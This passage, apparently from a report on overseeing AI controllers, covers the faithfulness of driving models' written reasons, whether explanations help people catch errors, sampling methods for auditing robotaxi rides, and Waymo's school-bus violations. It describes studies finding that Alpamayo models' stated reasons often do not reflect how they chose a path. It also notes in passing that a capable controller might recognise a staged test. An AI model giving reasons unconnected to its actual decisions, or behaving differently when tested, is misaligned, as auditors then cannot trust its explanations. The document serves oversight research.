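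GridOptions is also a test case for AI4REALNET, an EU project on AI for electricity grids, railways and air traffic. The project's *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) lists measures of uncertainty among the features that AI tools for the grid still need. Without such measures, a plan that loads a line to 95% of its limit looks safe, although the line would overload if flows were 6% above the forecast. According to CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the project had defined 62 performance indicators and 12 test scenarios by September 2025, with protocols for measuring operators' trust and workload. It reports no results from operators for that period.

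Trials of such tools have been small from the start. Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022) had one participant in their pilot of a neural network that recommends responses to possible equipment failures, described in *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*.

### Reasons written by driving models

Some newer driving models write a reason before they choose a path. NVIDIA's Alpamayo models produce a sentence such as "Nudge left due to the stopped truck", which *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) calls a chain of causation. An overseer could read thousands of these sentences much faster than they could watch thousands of videos, but the sentences help find the causes of a model's behavior only if they reflect how it actually chose its path.

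Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish faithful reasoning, which shows how the model chose its action, from functional reasoning, which improves the driving whether or not it is faithful. They checked 200 samples from Alpamayo models before and after a round of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. The training often improved the path even when the written reason stayed the same or got worse.

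According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), the part of Alpamayo that produces the path uses the camera images, the car's recent motion and the written reason. It can therefore produce a good path from the images and motion even if the written reason is wrong.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested how much the sentence matters. They kept the camera images fixed, edited the model's own reason, and measured how far the path moved on average. From this they subtracted the movement caused by a harmless rewording. They then compared the result with the effect of blanking the cameras, which they set at 100%. In a separate test, they compared the direction in the unedited reason with the side on which the path ended:

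| Model | Effect of deleting the reason | Effect of rewriting the decision | Path matched stated direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.2% | 19% | 71 of 155 (46%) |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7% | 15% | 59 of 121 (49%) |
| AutoVLA | 26% | 10% | 66 of 74 (89%) |
| ORION | 7% | −1% | Too few cases |

The ORION figures come from a different set of scenes. For Alpamayo-1.5, deleting the reason had almost no more effect than rewording it, although a false reason did move the path. This suggests that the images and motion usually give the model enough information, and that the reason matters mainly when it conflicts with them.

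AutoVLA shows why a reason that matches the action can still be unfaithful. The direction stated in its text matched its path 89% of the time, but rewriting the stated decision had less than half the effect of deleting the text. The text and the path probably agree largely because the model derives both from the same images and driving instructions. An auditor could use the text to predict a turn, but shouldn't assume that it explains why the model turned.

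The test may be too harsh on Alpamayo-1.5, whose 46% is no better than chance. The examples in the paper are small nudges around obstacles, and the researchers judged direction by where the path ended. A car that nudges left on a road that bends right could therefore be counted as going right. AutoVLA's left and right paths were about 7 metres apart on another set of scenes, so its statements probably described real turns more often.

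There is also a conflict between faithfulness and safety. If someone changes the reason to "the path ahead is clear" while a pedestrian is in view, a fully faithful model would drive on, when the safe response is to use what its cameras show and stop. The small effect of edited reasons is therefore a problem for anyone who relies on the text to explain decisions, but it doesn't show that the cars drive badly.

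Manalu and colleagues also edited the images to remove the object cited in the model's reason. The new reasons no longer mentioned the object, so the text depends on the scene. But the new path didn't always match the new reason.

In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that understand a scene also plan better. They asked 13 models, ten of them built for driving, which objects affected the car and what would happen if the scene changed. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, and four did worse than chance. Models that answered better weren't reliably better at adjusting their paths to the changed scenes. But with only ten driving models, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant, so a moderate link could easily have been missed.

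Training can make the reasons more consistent. Foutter and colleagues built a second model to check whether each reason fits the scene, the planned manoeuvre and the path, and rewarded the driving model when its reasons passed. This raised their faithfulness score by 4% over the best existing training method and made the driving model 1.6 times as responsive to rare changes in synthetic scenes. But the score measures consistency, and the researchers point out that a model can reach its decision some other way and then write a perfectly consistent reason for it.

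For now, an investigator should treat a written reason as a lead. If a car's written reason is a stopped truck, the video can confirm that the truck was there, and a replay without the truck can test whether it affected the car's decision.

### Whether explanations help people catch errors

Even a faithful explanation is of little use for oversight if it makes people more willing to accept mistakes. Several early experiments found this problem. In a 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, people judged product reviews and answered law school admission questions with help from an AI. Explanations made them more likely to accept its answers, right or wrong. In another study from that year, by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people estimated apartment prices with help from a model. Those who could see how the model worked were less able to correct its large mistakes, possibly because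 they had too much information to take in.

Overall accuracy can hide this effect. In this invented example, a controller makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct recommendations accepted | 855 of 950 | 931 of 950 |
| Wrong recommendations caught | 20 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Right decisions in total | 875 | 941 |

The explanations raise the share of right decisions from 87.5% to 94.1%, but people catch half as many errors. That loss outweighs the gain if a single error can black out a city.

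Later work found that explanations do help under some conditions. In 2023 Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues reported five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer much easier to check. When checking was as much work as solving the maze, people tended to accept the answer. This is encouraging for the corridor pictures and the GridOptions table, which both make checking easier. A sentence about a stopped truck helps the overseer check that the truck exists, but not whether it caused the manoeuvre.

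*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), a recent experiment on parole decisions, also found a benefit. The researchers simulated both the AI's recommendations and the explanations so that they could control the bias, and they acknowledge that this limits how far the result applies to real systems. Unlike a fleet operator investigating an unknown fault, they knew exactly what bias they had introduced.

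Researchers also need to choose the right measure. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a 70-participant trial designed to test whether explanations help people recognise the causes of an agent's failures, and whether they increase satisfaction and trust. For oversight, recognising the causes of failures matters most. More trust is an improvement only if the controller deserves it, so a trial should include wrong decisions and count how many of them participants catch.

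In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) propose a framework in which overseers need both the understanding to recognise a problem and the power to intervene, along with enough time and resources. They warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for harm they cannot prevent.

TenneT's operators do well by this standard when they plan the day before, because they have an evening to decide, the authority to reject a plan, and 20 to 30 alternatives to consider. A warehouse supervisor can't keep up with routing decisions, so an explanation of each one would be useless in the moment, though it could help an engineer fix the routing software later. Waymo's remote agents have seconds to understand a street, and the car can reject their answer. An auditor has plenty of time, but a correct diagnosis protects nobody unless the auditor can get the software changed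 or the cars taken off the road.

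## Spot checks: how much a sample of decisions can show

Waymo was giving 400,000 rides each week in early 2026. Nobody can study all of them, so auditors have to rely on spot checks. The size of the sample and how they chose it determine what they can conclude.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose a fraction p of all rides contain a failure, such as driving into a closed lane. If reviewers pick n rides at random, the chance that none of them contains a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

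1. (1 − p)^n = 0.05
2. n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n

If a sample of n decisions contains no failures, the statistical rule of three gives 3/n as a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, such a sample would turn up less than 5% of the time.

For 1,000 clean rides the bound is 0.3%, or up to 1,200 bad rides a week out of 400,000. The bound hardly depends on the size of the fleet, so an operator that keeps reviewing 1,000 rides while its service grows will tolerate more failures. At 500,000 rides a week, a clean sample of 1,000 would be consistent with up to 1,500 bad rides.

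The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every failure. If they catch only 60%, the chance that a random ride leads to a reported failure is 0.6p. Setting 0.6p equal to 3/n gives p = 5/n, so a clean sample is now consistent with up to 2,000 bad rides a week.

Random samples are much better at finding common faults than rare ones. An error in 1% of rides would appear about ten times in a sample of 1,000, and even careless reviewers would probably notice it.

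### Finding rare faults

Now suppose that 20 rides in six million contain a dangerous error, roughly the scale of Waymo's trouble with stopped school buses. Six million rides is 15 weeks of service at 400,000 a week, and reviewing 1,000 a week gives a sample of 15,000. The expected number of bad rides in the sample is

15,000 × 20 / 6,000,000 = 0.05

The reviewers have about a 5% chance of seeing at least one. For a 95% chance, they would have to review about 14% of all rides, or 835,000. At five minutes per ride, that would take 116 people working full-time for the 15 weeks.

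Reviewers can do better if they know where failures are likely. In stratified sampling, they divide the rides into groups, called strata, and sample each one separately. Suppose a city's list of road works shows that 4,000 of the week's 400,000 rides passed through a work zone. The reviewers take half of their sample from those rides:

| | Rides through work zones | All other rides |
| --- | --- | --- |
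| Rides in the week | 4,000 | 396,000 |
| Rides reviewed | 500 | 500 |
| Weight of each reviewed ride | 8 | 792 |
| Failures found | 10 | 0 |
| Estimated failures in the week | 80 | 0 |
| 95% upper bound | 136 | 2,376 |

The estimate weights each reviewed ride by the number of rides it represents, so a failure in a work zone counts as eight. Without the weights, the estimate from ten such failures in 1,000 reviews would be 4,000 bad rides in the week, 50 times too many.

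The same method works for risk-weighted sampling, in which each ride has its own chance of selection, π, that might rise with hard braking or an unfamiliar street. The estimated number of failures is the sum of 1/π over the failures found. A bad ride with a π of 1/8 enters the sample one time in eight and counts as eight when it does, so on average it counts once. The estimate is therefore unbiased, provided that every ride's π is known and above zero. The chance also shouldn't be tiny, because a single sampled bad ride with a π of 1 in 10,000 adds 10,000 failures to the estimate.

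Reviewing more of the risky rides finds more faults but doesn't necessarily improve the estimate of the total. Suppose the true failure rates are 2% in work zones and 0.02% elsewhere, or about 80 failures a week in each group. A simple random sample of 1,000 would contain no failures two times out of three, while the split sample would contain about ten. But the standard error of the estimated total is about 250 rides with either design, because each failure the split sample finds outside the work zones adds 792 to the estimate. Assigning only about 90 of the 1,000 reviews to work zones gives the most precise total, with a standard error of about 195. The best split therefore depends on whether the operator mainly wants to find faults or estimate how many there are.

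### Stopping a review early

Reviewers can save work by stopping when the answer is clear, but only if they set the stopping rule beforehand. If they run an ordinary test with a 5% error rate after each tenth of the sample and stop at the first significant result, their chance of a false positive rises to about 19%.

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, avoids this. Suppose an operator is content with a failure rate of 0.1%, wants to withdraw the software if the rate is 0.5%, and accepts a 5% risk of either mistake. The reviewers take rides in random order and keep a score that starts at zero:

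- For a failure, add ln(0.005 / 0.001) = 1.61.
- For a clean ride, subtract ln(0.999 / 0.995) = 0.004.
- Withdraw the software if the score reaches ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94, and accept it if the score falls to −2.94.

If they find no failures, they can accept the software after 734 rides. They can withdraw it after two failures in the first 70 rides or three in the first 472. A fixed-sample test with the same error rates would need about 1,830 rides. The sequential test can occasionally take longer, because each failure that doesn't lead to withdrawal delays acceptance by about 400 rides.

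### Miles without a death

The rule of three also applies to miles. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. Americans were then dying in crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, so the answer was

3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, had 55 cars at the time and had driven about 1.3 million miles. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would have needed 12.5 years to cover the required distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies couldn't prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. A fleet that drives four million miles a week covers the same distance in about 69 weeks.

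Fleets are now large enough to make this test practical, but it is weaker than it sounds because the 275 million miles must be free of deaths, whoever is at fault. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) proposed a method for zero to ten fatal crashes, because the normal distribution is inaccurate for such small counts.

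Measuring the death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating the rate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths. At the human death rate, a fleet driving four million miles a week would take 42 years, or 8.8 billion miles, to record that many. A safer fleet would need even more miles because it would have fewer deaths per mile.

### Robotaxi crash comparisons

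Injuries are now common enough to compare. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. It reports 82% fewer crashes with an injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. Waymo doesn't test deaths separately because it has too few miles.

The independent comparison covers fewer miles. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by car insurers, studied crashes from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers, counting only the kind that people would typically report to the police. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers in independent safety* (2026) gives the rates behind that figure.

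| | Waymo | IIHS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million | About 50 million |
| Crashes counted | Any reported injury | Police-reportable |
| Waymo crashes per million miles | 0.67 | 1.28 |
| Human crashes per million miles | 3.77 | 4.06 |
| Difference | −82% | −68% |

Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports that NHTSA requires of every company with automated vehicles. For human drivers, it uses police records and estimates of miles driven in the same counties, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the injury figure for human drivers because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police.

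That last adjustment substantially increases the estimated benefit. When Waymo announced the results in September, it wrote that at least 841 people had avoided injuries. The 841 is the difference between 182 actual injury crashes and an estimated 1,023 for human drivers. Without the adjustment, the difference would be about 510 crashes and the reduction 74%. Some adjustment is fair because some crashes go unreported, but the national estimate may not be accurate for these cities.

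The 95% figure comes from comparing about three serious crashes with an expected 58. With so few crashes, the true reduction, though still large, could plausibly be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, even if the human benchmark is exactly right.

IIHS researchers had to judge from each report whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They first removed about a quarter of the crashes, including cases in which the automation was off or the car wasn't on a public road. They classed 22% of the remaining 736 crashes, which involved cars from all companies, as police-reportable. Only 64 of the police-reportable crashes involved driverless Waymos, so the results for single cities are uncertain. The driverless Waymos' rate of such crashes was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin.

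Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint Real*, objects that crash data on driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. IIHS largely agrees. Its president says the current system isn't good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion, and only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate the other companies' crash rates. According to Quartz (2026), analysts also note that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped.

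Empty cars complicate the comparison too. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crashes instead of the rate, so it doesn't need mileage. Among the more severe crashes from 2021 to 2024, 28% of those involving driverless cars injured somebody, compared with 66% of those involving human drivers. But more than half of the driverless cars had no passenger. Among those with passengers, the share of crashes that injured somebody was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its figures include injuries to anyone in the crash, and that crashes in which an airbag deployed also fell by 82%. The airbag figure is a good answer because Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anybody is in the car.

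Jang also found that driverless cars seldom run into the back of other vehicles. In the more severe rear-end crashes, they struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were struck, whereas human drivers do each about equally often. Abrupt braking could contribute to this low ratio by causing more drivers to hit them from behind. Jang saw no sign of that in how often the cars were stationary when hit, but that check would miss a car that braked hard and was still moving when hit.

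Together, the comparisons are strong evidence that Waymo's cars have injured fewer people per mile on city streets than human drivers do. They are much weaker evidence that the controller obeys the rules, because a car that enters a closed lane and leaves without hitting anything adds miles to the calculation but no crash. Waymo's comparison also excludes freeways, where its cars drove into work zones this autumn.

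### How companies choose what to review

Most reviews that companies describe begin with an event, such as a crash. A crash leads to a federal report, and Waymo also requests the police report for the most serious cases. Reviewing crashes is a sensible use of reviewers' time, because a crash is much more likely than a random ride to reveal a fault. But it can't show how common a fault is among rides that end without a crash.

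Engineers can then replay an event in simulation to check whether new software handles it better. Waymo did something similar with fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it took the place of the driver who started it, and 82% when it took the place of the other driver. The results are encouraging, but the crashes all came from human mistakes, so they are a poor test for errors that human drivers rarely make, such as waiting at a dark traffic signal for a remote agent's reply. Replays also become less reliable once the simulated car leaves the original path, because engineers have to guess how everyone else would have reacted.

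On the power grid, an auditor can sample devices instead of rides. PJM allows a 2% metering error, so 40 dead batteries in a group of 2,000 home batteries can go unnoticed. If PJM uses its right to request device data and checks 150 batteries at random, it has a 96% chance of including at least one of the 40. An auditor should compare the company's records with readings from the meter at the house, since a faulty battery may report that it is working. Belenky gives no sample size or schedule for such audits.

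Routine spot checks are harder to assess. Waymo's safety data and its account of remote assistance don't show how many ordinary rides people review, how they choose those rides, or how many failures they miss. Neither *DEEPFLEET* nor Ocado's accounts of its robots mention spot checks of individual decisions. The companies may well do them, but outsiders can't apply the rule of three without knowing how many decisions were checked.

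Research offers few established methods to borrow. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviews 58 documents on audits that examine how an AI system works with its surroundings. About two-thirds proposed or discussed an audit instead of applying an existing method, and only 6.9% concerned robots. The searches ended in November 2024, so the review misses two years of a fast-growing field.

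### Measuring what reviewers miss

An operator can measure its reviewers' miss rate by planting recordings with known failures among the real ones. Airports do this with baggage screeners, using software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener notices.

If reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted failures, the best estimate of their detection rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 45% to 74%. At a 45% detection rate, a clean sample of 1,000 rides would be consistent with up to about 2,700 bad rides a week, compared with 2,000 at 60%. The operator could narrow the interval by planting more failures.

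The planted failures have to be as subtle as real ones, which is difficult because engineers can only copy the kinds of failure they know about. Reviewers also search better when they find something more often. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching cluttered images for tools missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Fifty planted failures in 1,000 recordings could therefore make reviewers more alert than usual. This helps if the operator plants failures all the time, but if it plants them only during an occasional test, the measured miss rate will be too low.

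Planted recordings test only the reviewers. Staging a false lane closure in front of a real car would test the controller, though a more capable controller might recognise the test.

Two people can also review the same rides independently. Suppose the first finds 12 failures, the second finds 10, and 6 failures are on both lists. The second reviewer caught half of the first one's 12, so if those 10 are also half of all failures, there are about 20. Together they found 16, which leaves about 4 that both missed. This method doesn't require planted cases, but it underestimates the total if the same failures are hard for both reviewers to see.

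### Biased and outdated samples

The formulas assume that reviewers pick rides at random. In practice, the controller often influences which rides they pick, because hard braking, low confidence and requests for help are convenient triggers for a review. Suppose 100 rides contain a failure and the controller flags 70 of them. Reviewers who study every flagged ride will see those 70 failures but none of the other 30. Adding a random sample of unflagged rides gives those 30 a chance of being reviewed.

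Missing records can bias a random sample. If 50 of 1,000 selected rides have no usable video, a reviewer might set them aside and report 950 clean rides. The rule of three would then give an upper limit of about 1,260 bad rides a week. But if the fault that caused the bad driving also damaged the recordings, all 50 rides could be bad, which would mean about 20,000 a week. Reviewers should report missing records as a separate result and investigate some of them by other means.

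Records can also look complete but leave out what matters. Jang used a language model to judge, from the companies' written descriptions, whether each crash was serious enough to report to the police. In 112 crashes, a separate field on the form showed that an airbag had deployed. The model classed 20 of them as not reportable because the description didn't mention the airbag. It also tended to follow the company's framing. In 26 crashes, the points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model classed it as the striking vehicle in only 7. An auditor who relies on an operator's summaries is likely to have the same problem, whether or not the auditor uses AI.

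Knowing how a ride ended can also bias a reviewer. In a 1991 study by Robert Caplan and colleagues, anaesthetists judged the care in a set of medical cases. When the researchers changed only the injury, from temporary to permanent, the share of "appropriate care" ratings fell by 31 percentage points. The reverse error is probably a bigger problem in spot checks, because nearly every sampled ride ends safely, and a safe ending can make a reckless manoeuvre look acceptable. Reviewers can reduce the bias by pausing the recording just after a decision and judging that decision before watching the rest.

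Sampling related rides can also create false confidence. Pulling 20 rides from each of 50 cars is easier than picking 1,000 rides from the whole fleet, but rides by the same car may share a dirty sensor or a difficult neighbourhood. If the correlation between rides by the same car is 0.1, the sample gives only as much information as 1,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.1) = 345 independent rides. Finding no bad rides in the sample would then be consistent with up to about 3,500 bad rides a week, instead of 1,200.

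Choosing each ride separately solves that problem for the week in question but not for later weeks. Before the San Francisco power cut, even a random sample of rides would have contained almost no dark traffic signals and none of the queues for remote help. Operators need simulations and drills to prepare for events that affect many cars at once.

A software update can make even a good sample obsolete. Waymo combines all its software versions in its crash statistics because dividing the miles would leave too few for each version. Suppose a company drives four million miles a week and updates its software every four weeks, so each version covers 16 million miles. If a version has no serious-injury crashes, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.19 per million miles on its crash rate, just under the human benchmark of 0.21. But a version with ten times Waymo's average rate so far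 would still have no such crashes about one time in six.

Waymo therefore relies on testing each version before release and uses crash statistics as a check afterwards. A company can also save every failure its reviewers find and replay it on each new version. This shows whether an old fault has returned, but reviewers need a fresh random sample to look for new ones.

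## Evidence from outside the operator's own data

Spot checks rely on the operator's recordings, so auditors can find only what the operator recorded, kept and handed over. Sometimes other people have recordings too. The school district in Austin, Texas, has cameras on all 519 of its buses, which film vehicles that pass while a bus is stopped with its stop arm out. In the autumn of 2025, the cameras repeatedly filmed Waymo's driverless cars passing stopped buses in this way.

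### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children, and wait until it turns off its red lights and retracts its stop arm. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around its front and down the other side while children were getting off. A phone video of this spread online. In NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, Waymo said that the bus was blocking a driveway the car was leaving, that the bus's lights and stop sign weren't visible, and that the car kept a safe distance from the children.

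The federal regulator NHTSA opened an inquiry on 17 October. Its opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), cites media reports as the reason for the inquiry and records one incident and no crashes. Because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, NHTSA thought earlier incidents were likely.

Atlanta's schools had reported Waymo cars passing stopped school buses six times since May, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta* (2025). The Atlanta case prompted Austin's school district to review its own footage. The district's assistant police chief told FOX 7 Austin, in *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, that bus drivers hadn't reported any of the passes. The camera system had been mailing fines to Waymo, but it had mailed more than 6,700 citations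 in total since August, and the district seems to have noticed the pattern only through that review.

School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* describes much of the dispute that followed. Waymo gave its own chronology in the recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 29 October 2025 | With 12 violations on camera, the district asks Waymo to fix the problem and pay $2,100 in fines |
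| 5 November | Waymo tells the district it has updated its software, and starts installing a fix across the fleet |
| 17 November | Waymo finishes installing the fix |
| 20 November | The district has counted 19 violations and demands that Waymo stop driving during school bus hours; Waymo declines |
| Early December | Waymo tests two cars around seven of the district's buses for four hours; two or three more violations follow |
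| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, all of which already have the fix |
| Mid-January 2026 | The district's count reaches 24 |

Waymo's explanation of the fault suggests that two reasonable rules interacted badly. Its cars wait for school buses, but they also try not to block buses and other priority vehicles. A software version released on 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The new software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, so the car drove on to clear the road. The fix gave priority to waiting for the bus.

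That fault can't explain every violation. Waymo linked 12 citations to it, all between 25 September and 14 November. Most cars didn't get the August software until mid-September, but Austin's violations began in the first week of school, and Atlanta's count goes back to May.

Waymo also had its own evidence. It wrote in the filing that field monitoring had identified a car that slowed to 5 miles an hour for a school bus on 22 September and then continued. The filing doesn't give a location, so this may or may not be the Atlanta case from the same day. In October, Waymo's engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. The outside cameras, however, gave the district and the regulator evidence that didn't depend on Waymo.

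### Whether the fix worked

The district wrote that five of the 19 violations it reported came after Waymo's letter of 5 November. This is weak evidence against the fix, because Waymo was still installing it and the last of the 19 was on 14 November. Later violations are stronger evidence. Education Week (2026) describes one from 19 December, in which a Waymo moved through an opposing lane as a child prepared to cross the street to the bus.

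The first 19 violations happened over about 12 school weeks, or 1.6 a week. Five more happened over the next six or so school weeks, through mid-January, or 0.8 a week. The rate halved, but with numbers this small, a drop that large would happen by chance about one time in seven if the fix had no effect.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a second inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, to assess whether the fix was adequate. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the agency found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. The fix may still have helped, since the fleet was growing and the period after it may have been much longer than the period before. NHTSA has kept its incident total confidential, so outsiders can't calculate a rate.

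Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had received no citations since March. If that is right, and Austin's cameras still catch every pass, it is strong evidence of improvement there. April to early November contains about 20 school weeks, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/20, or 0.15 violations a week, a tenth of the original rate. The lack of citations would be much weaker evidence about cities without cameras on their buses. In Atlanta, an officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law writes a report because the courts can't process a citation.

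It is also unclear whether Waymo's cars were worse than human drivers. Waymo believed the November software made them better, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, roughly estimated that they were perhaps ten times worse.

Waymo's 19 violations in Austin were about 0.3% of the 6,700 citations, so its record was better than average only if its cars made up more than 0.3% of the traffic that met stopped buses. Waymo's share of that traffic isn't public, and the cameras count only drivers who break the law. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. If that number were public, outsiders could calculate a violation rate for Waymo's cars.

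### A wrong answer from a remote agent

At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, a bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate, set out what happened next in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026):

1. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the bus.
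2. Three other cars passed the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The Waymo sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. A fourth car passed.
5. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed.

Five human-driven cars also passed the bus illegally, and nobody was hurt. Those drivers may have made the stop look unnecessary. Shepardson (2026) writes in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* that the passing cars prompted the Waymo's question, but the NTSB gives only the order of events.

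The car correctly kept waiting until a human agent gave it the wrong answer. The fault behind Waymo's earlier recall was different because it made cars drive on by themselves. Changing the software's priorities wouldn't prevent an agent's mistake. A better design might let an agent confirm that a bus is loading but require much stronger evidence before a "No" could release a car that has already stopped for one.

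The case also shows why investigators need both kinds of evidence. A bus camera can film a car stopping and then driving on, but it can't record a question sent to remote assistance in Michigan. Without the remote assistance records, the incident would have looked much like the earlier ones, and engineers might have searched the driving software for a fault that lay elsewhere.

In a brief response to the NTSB's preliminary account, Waymo said it appreciated the agency's work. When the investigation opened in January, its chief safety officer had pointed out that none of the incidents involved a collision and said he was confident that Waymo was safer around school buses than human drivers, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin*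 (2026) reports that the NTSB later added an incident from 25 March. The NTSB was still investigating in November and had not determined a probable cause. Koopman expected a final report to take 12 to 24 months, and the report's recommendations won't be binding.

### What crash counts leave out

Waymo responded to questions about the federal inquiry by citing a fivefold reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*. The reduction is real and important, but crash counts don't include cars that pass a stopped school bus without hitting anyone.

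On 23 January 2026, a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) records that the company told the agency the same day and filed the required crash report on 28 January, the day NHTSA opened an inquiry. By contrast, the Atlanta incident caused no crash, and NHTSA opened an inquiry 25 days later, after a member of the public provided a video. Similarly, in 2024 NHTSA learned of Waymo's collisions from required reports, but it learned of cars in opposing lanes and construction zones from public reports.

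Outside cameras can fill this gap for particular violations. Random spot checks would probably miss violations this rare, but the district in Austin had put cameras on every bus. Those cameras film only what happens around buses, so they would miss a Waymo that ignored a police officer two streets away.

Without cameras, outside evidence depends on who happens to be watching. Police in Wuhan learned from public calls that driverless taxis had stopped. The Los Angeles school district told Education Week that it had no documented violations around its buses, which could mean that Waymo's cars drove better there or that nobody recorded the violations. Koopman suggests that school districts consider bus cameras when robotaxis arrive. The cameras would also record human drivers, far more of whom break the same law. A survey-based estimate puts illegal passes of school buses in the United States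 at 42 million a year.

One outside recording can also give a regulator grounds to demand the operator's records. In its December letter, NHTSA asked for video of each incident from at least 30 seconds before the possible violation until 30 seconds after it, any video of remote assistance, and an explanation of the software's decision. It also asked how Waymo first learned of each incident, which would show how many the company's own monitoring had caught. Failing to answer fully can cost a company up to $27,874 per violation per day.

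### Cruise and the missing part of the story

The case of Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned by General Motors, shows the danger of relying on an operator's account. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise met with California's Department of Motor Vehicles the next day. The department later said it had seen video only up to the first stop and had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. In January 2024, a law firm hired by Cruise concluded that staff had tried to play the full video to regulators, but that a poor internet connection had probably interrupted it in some meetings. The firm also found that staff hadn't mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise's written crash reports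 to NHTSA also omitted the dragging.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to the state's Public Utilities Commission and $1.5 million to NHTSA. It also accepted a $500,000 criminal fine and admitted to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

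The collision triggered a crash report, as intended, but the people who wrote the report decided where its account of events ended. In its letter to Waymo, NHTSA sets a better standard for crashes. It asks for video until the car has come to rest and counts any safety-relevant activity after the collision as part of the crash, which would have included the dragging.

### What current rules require

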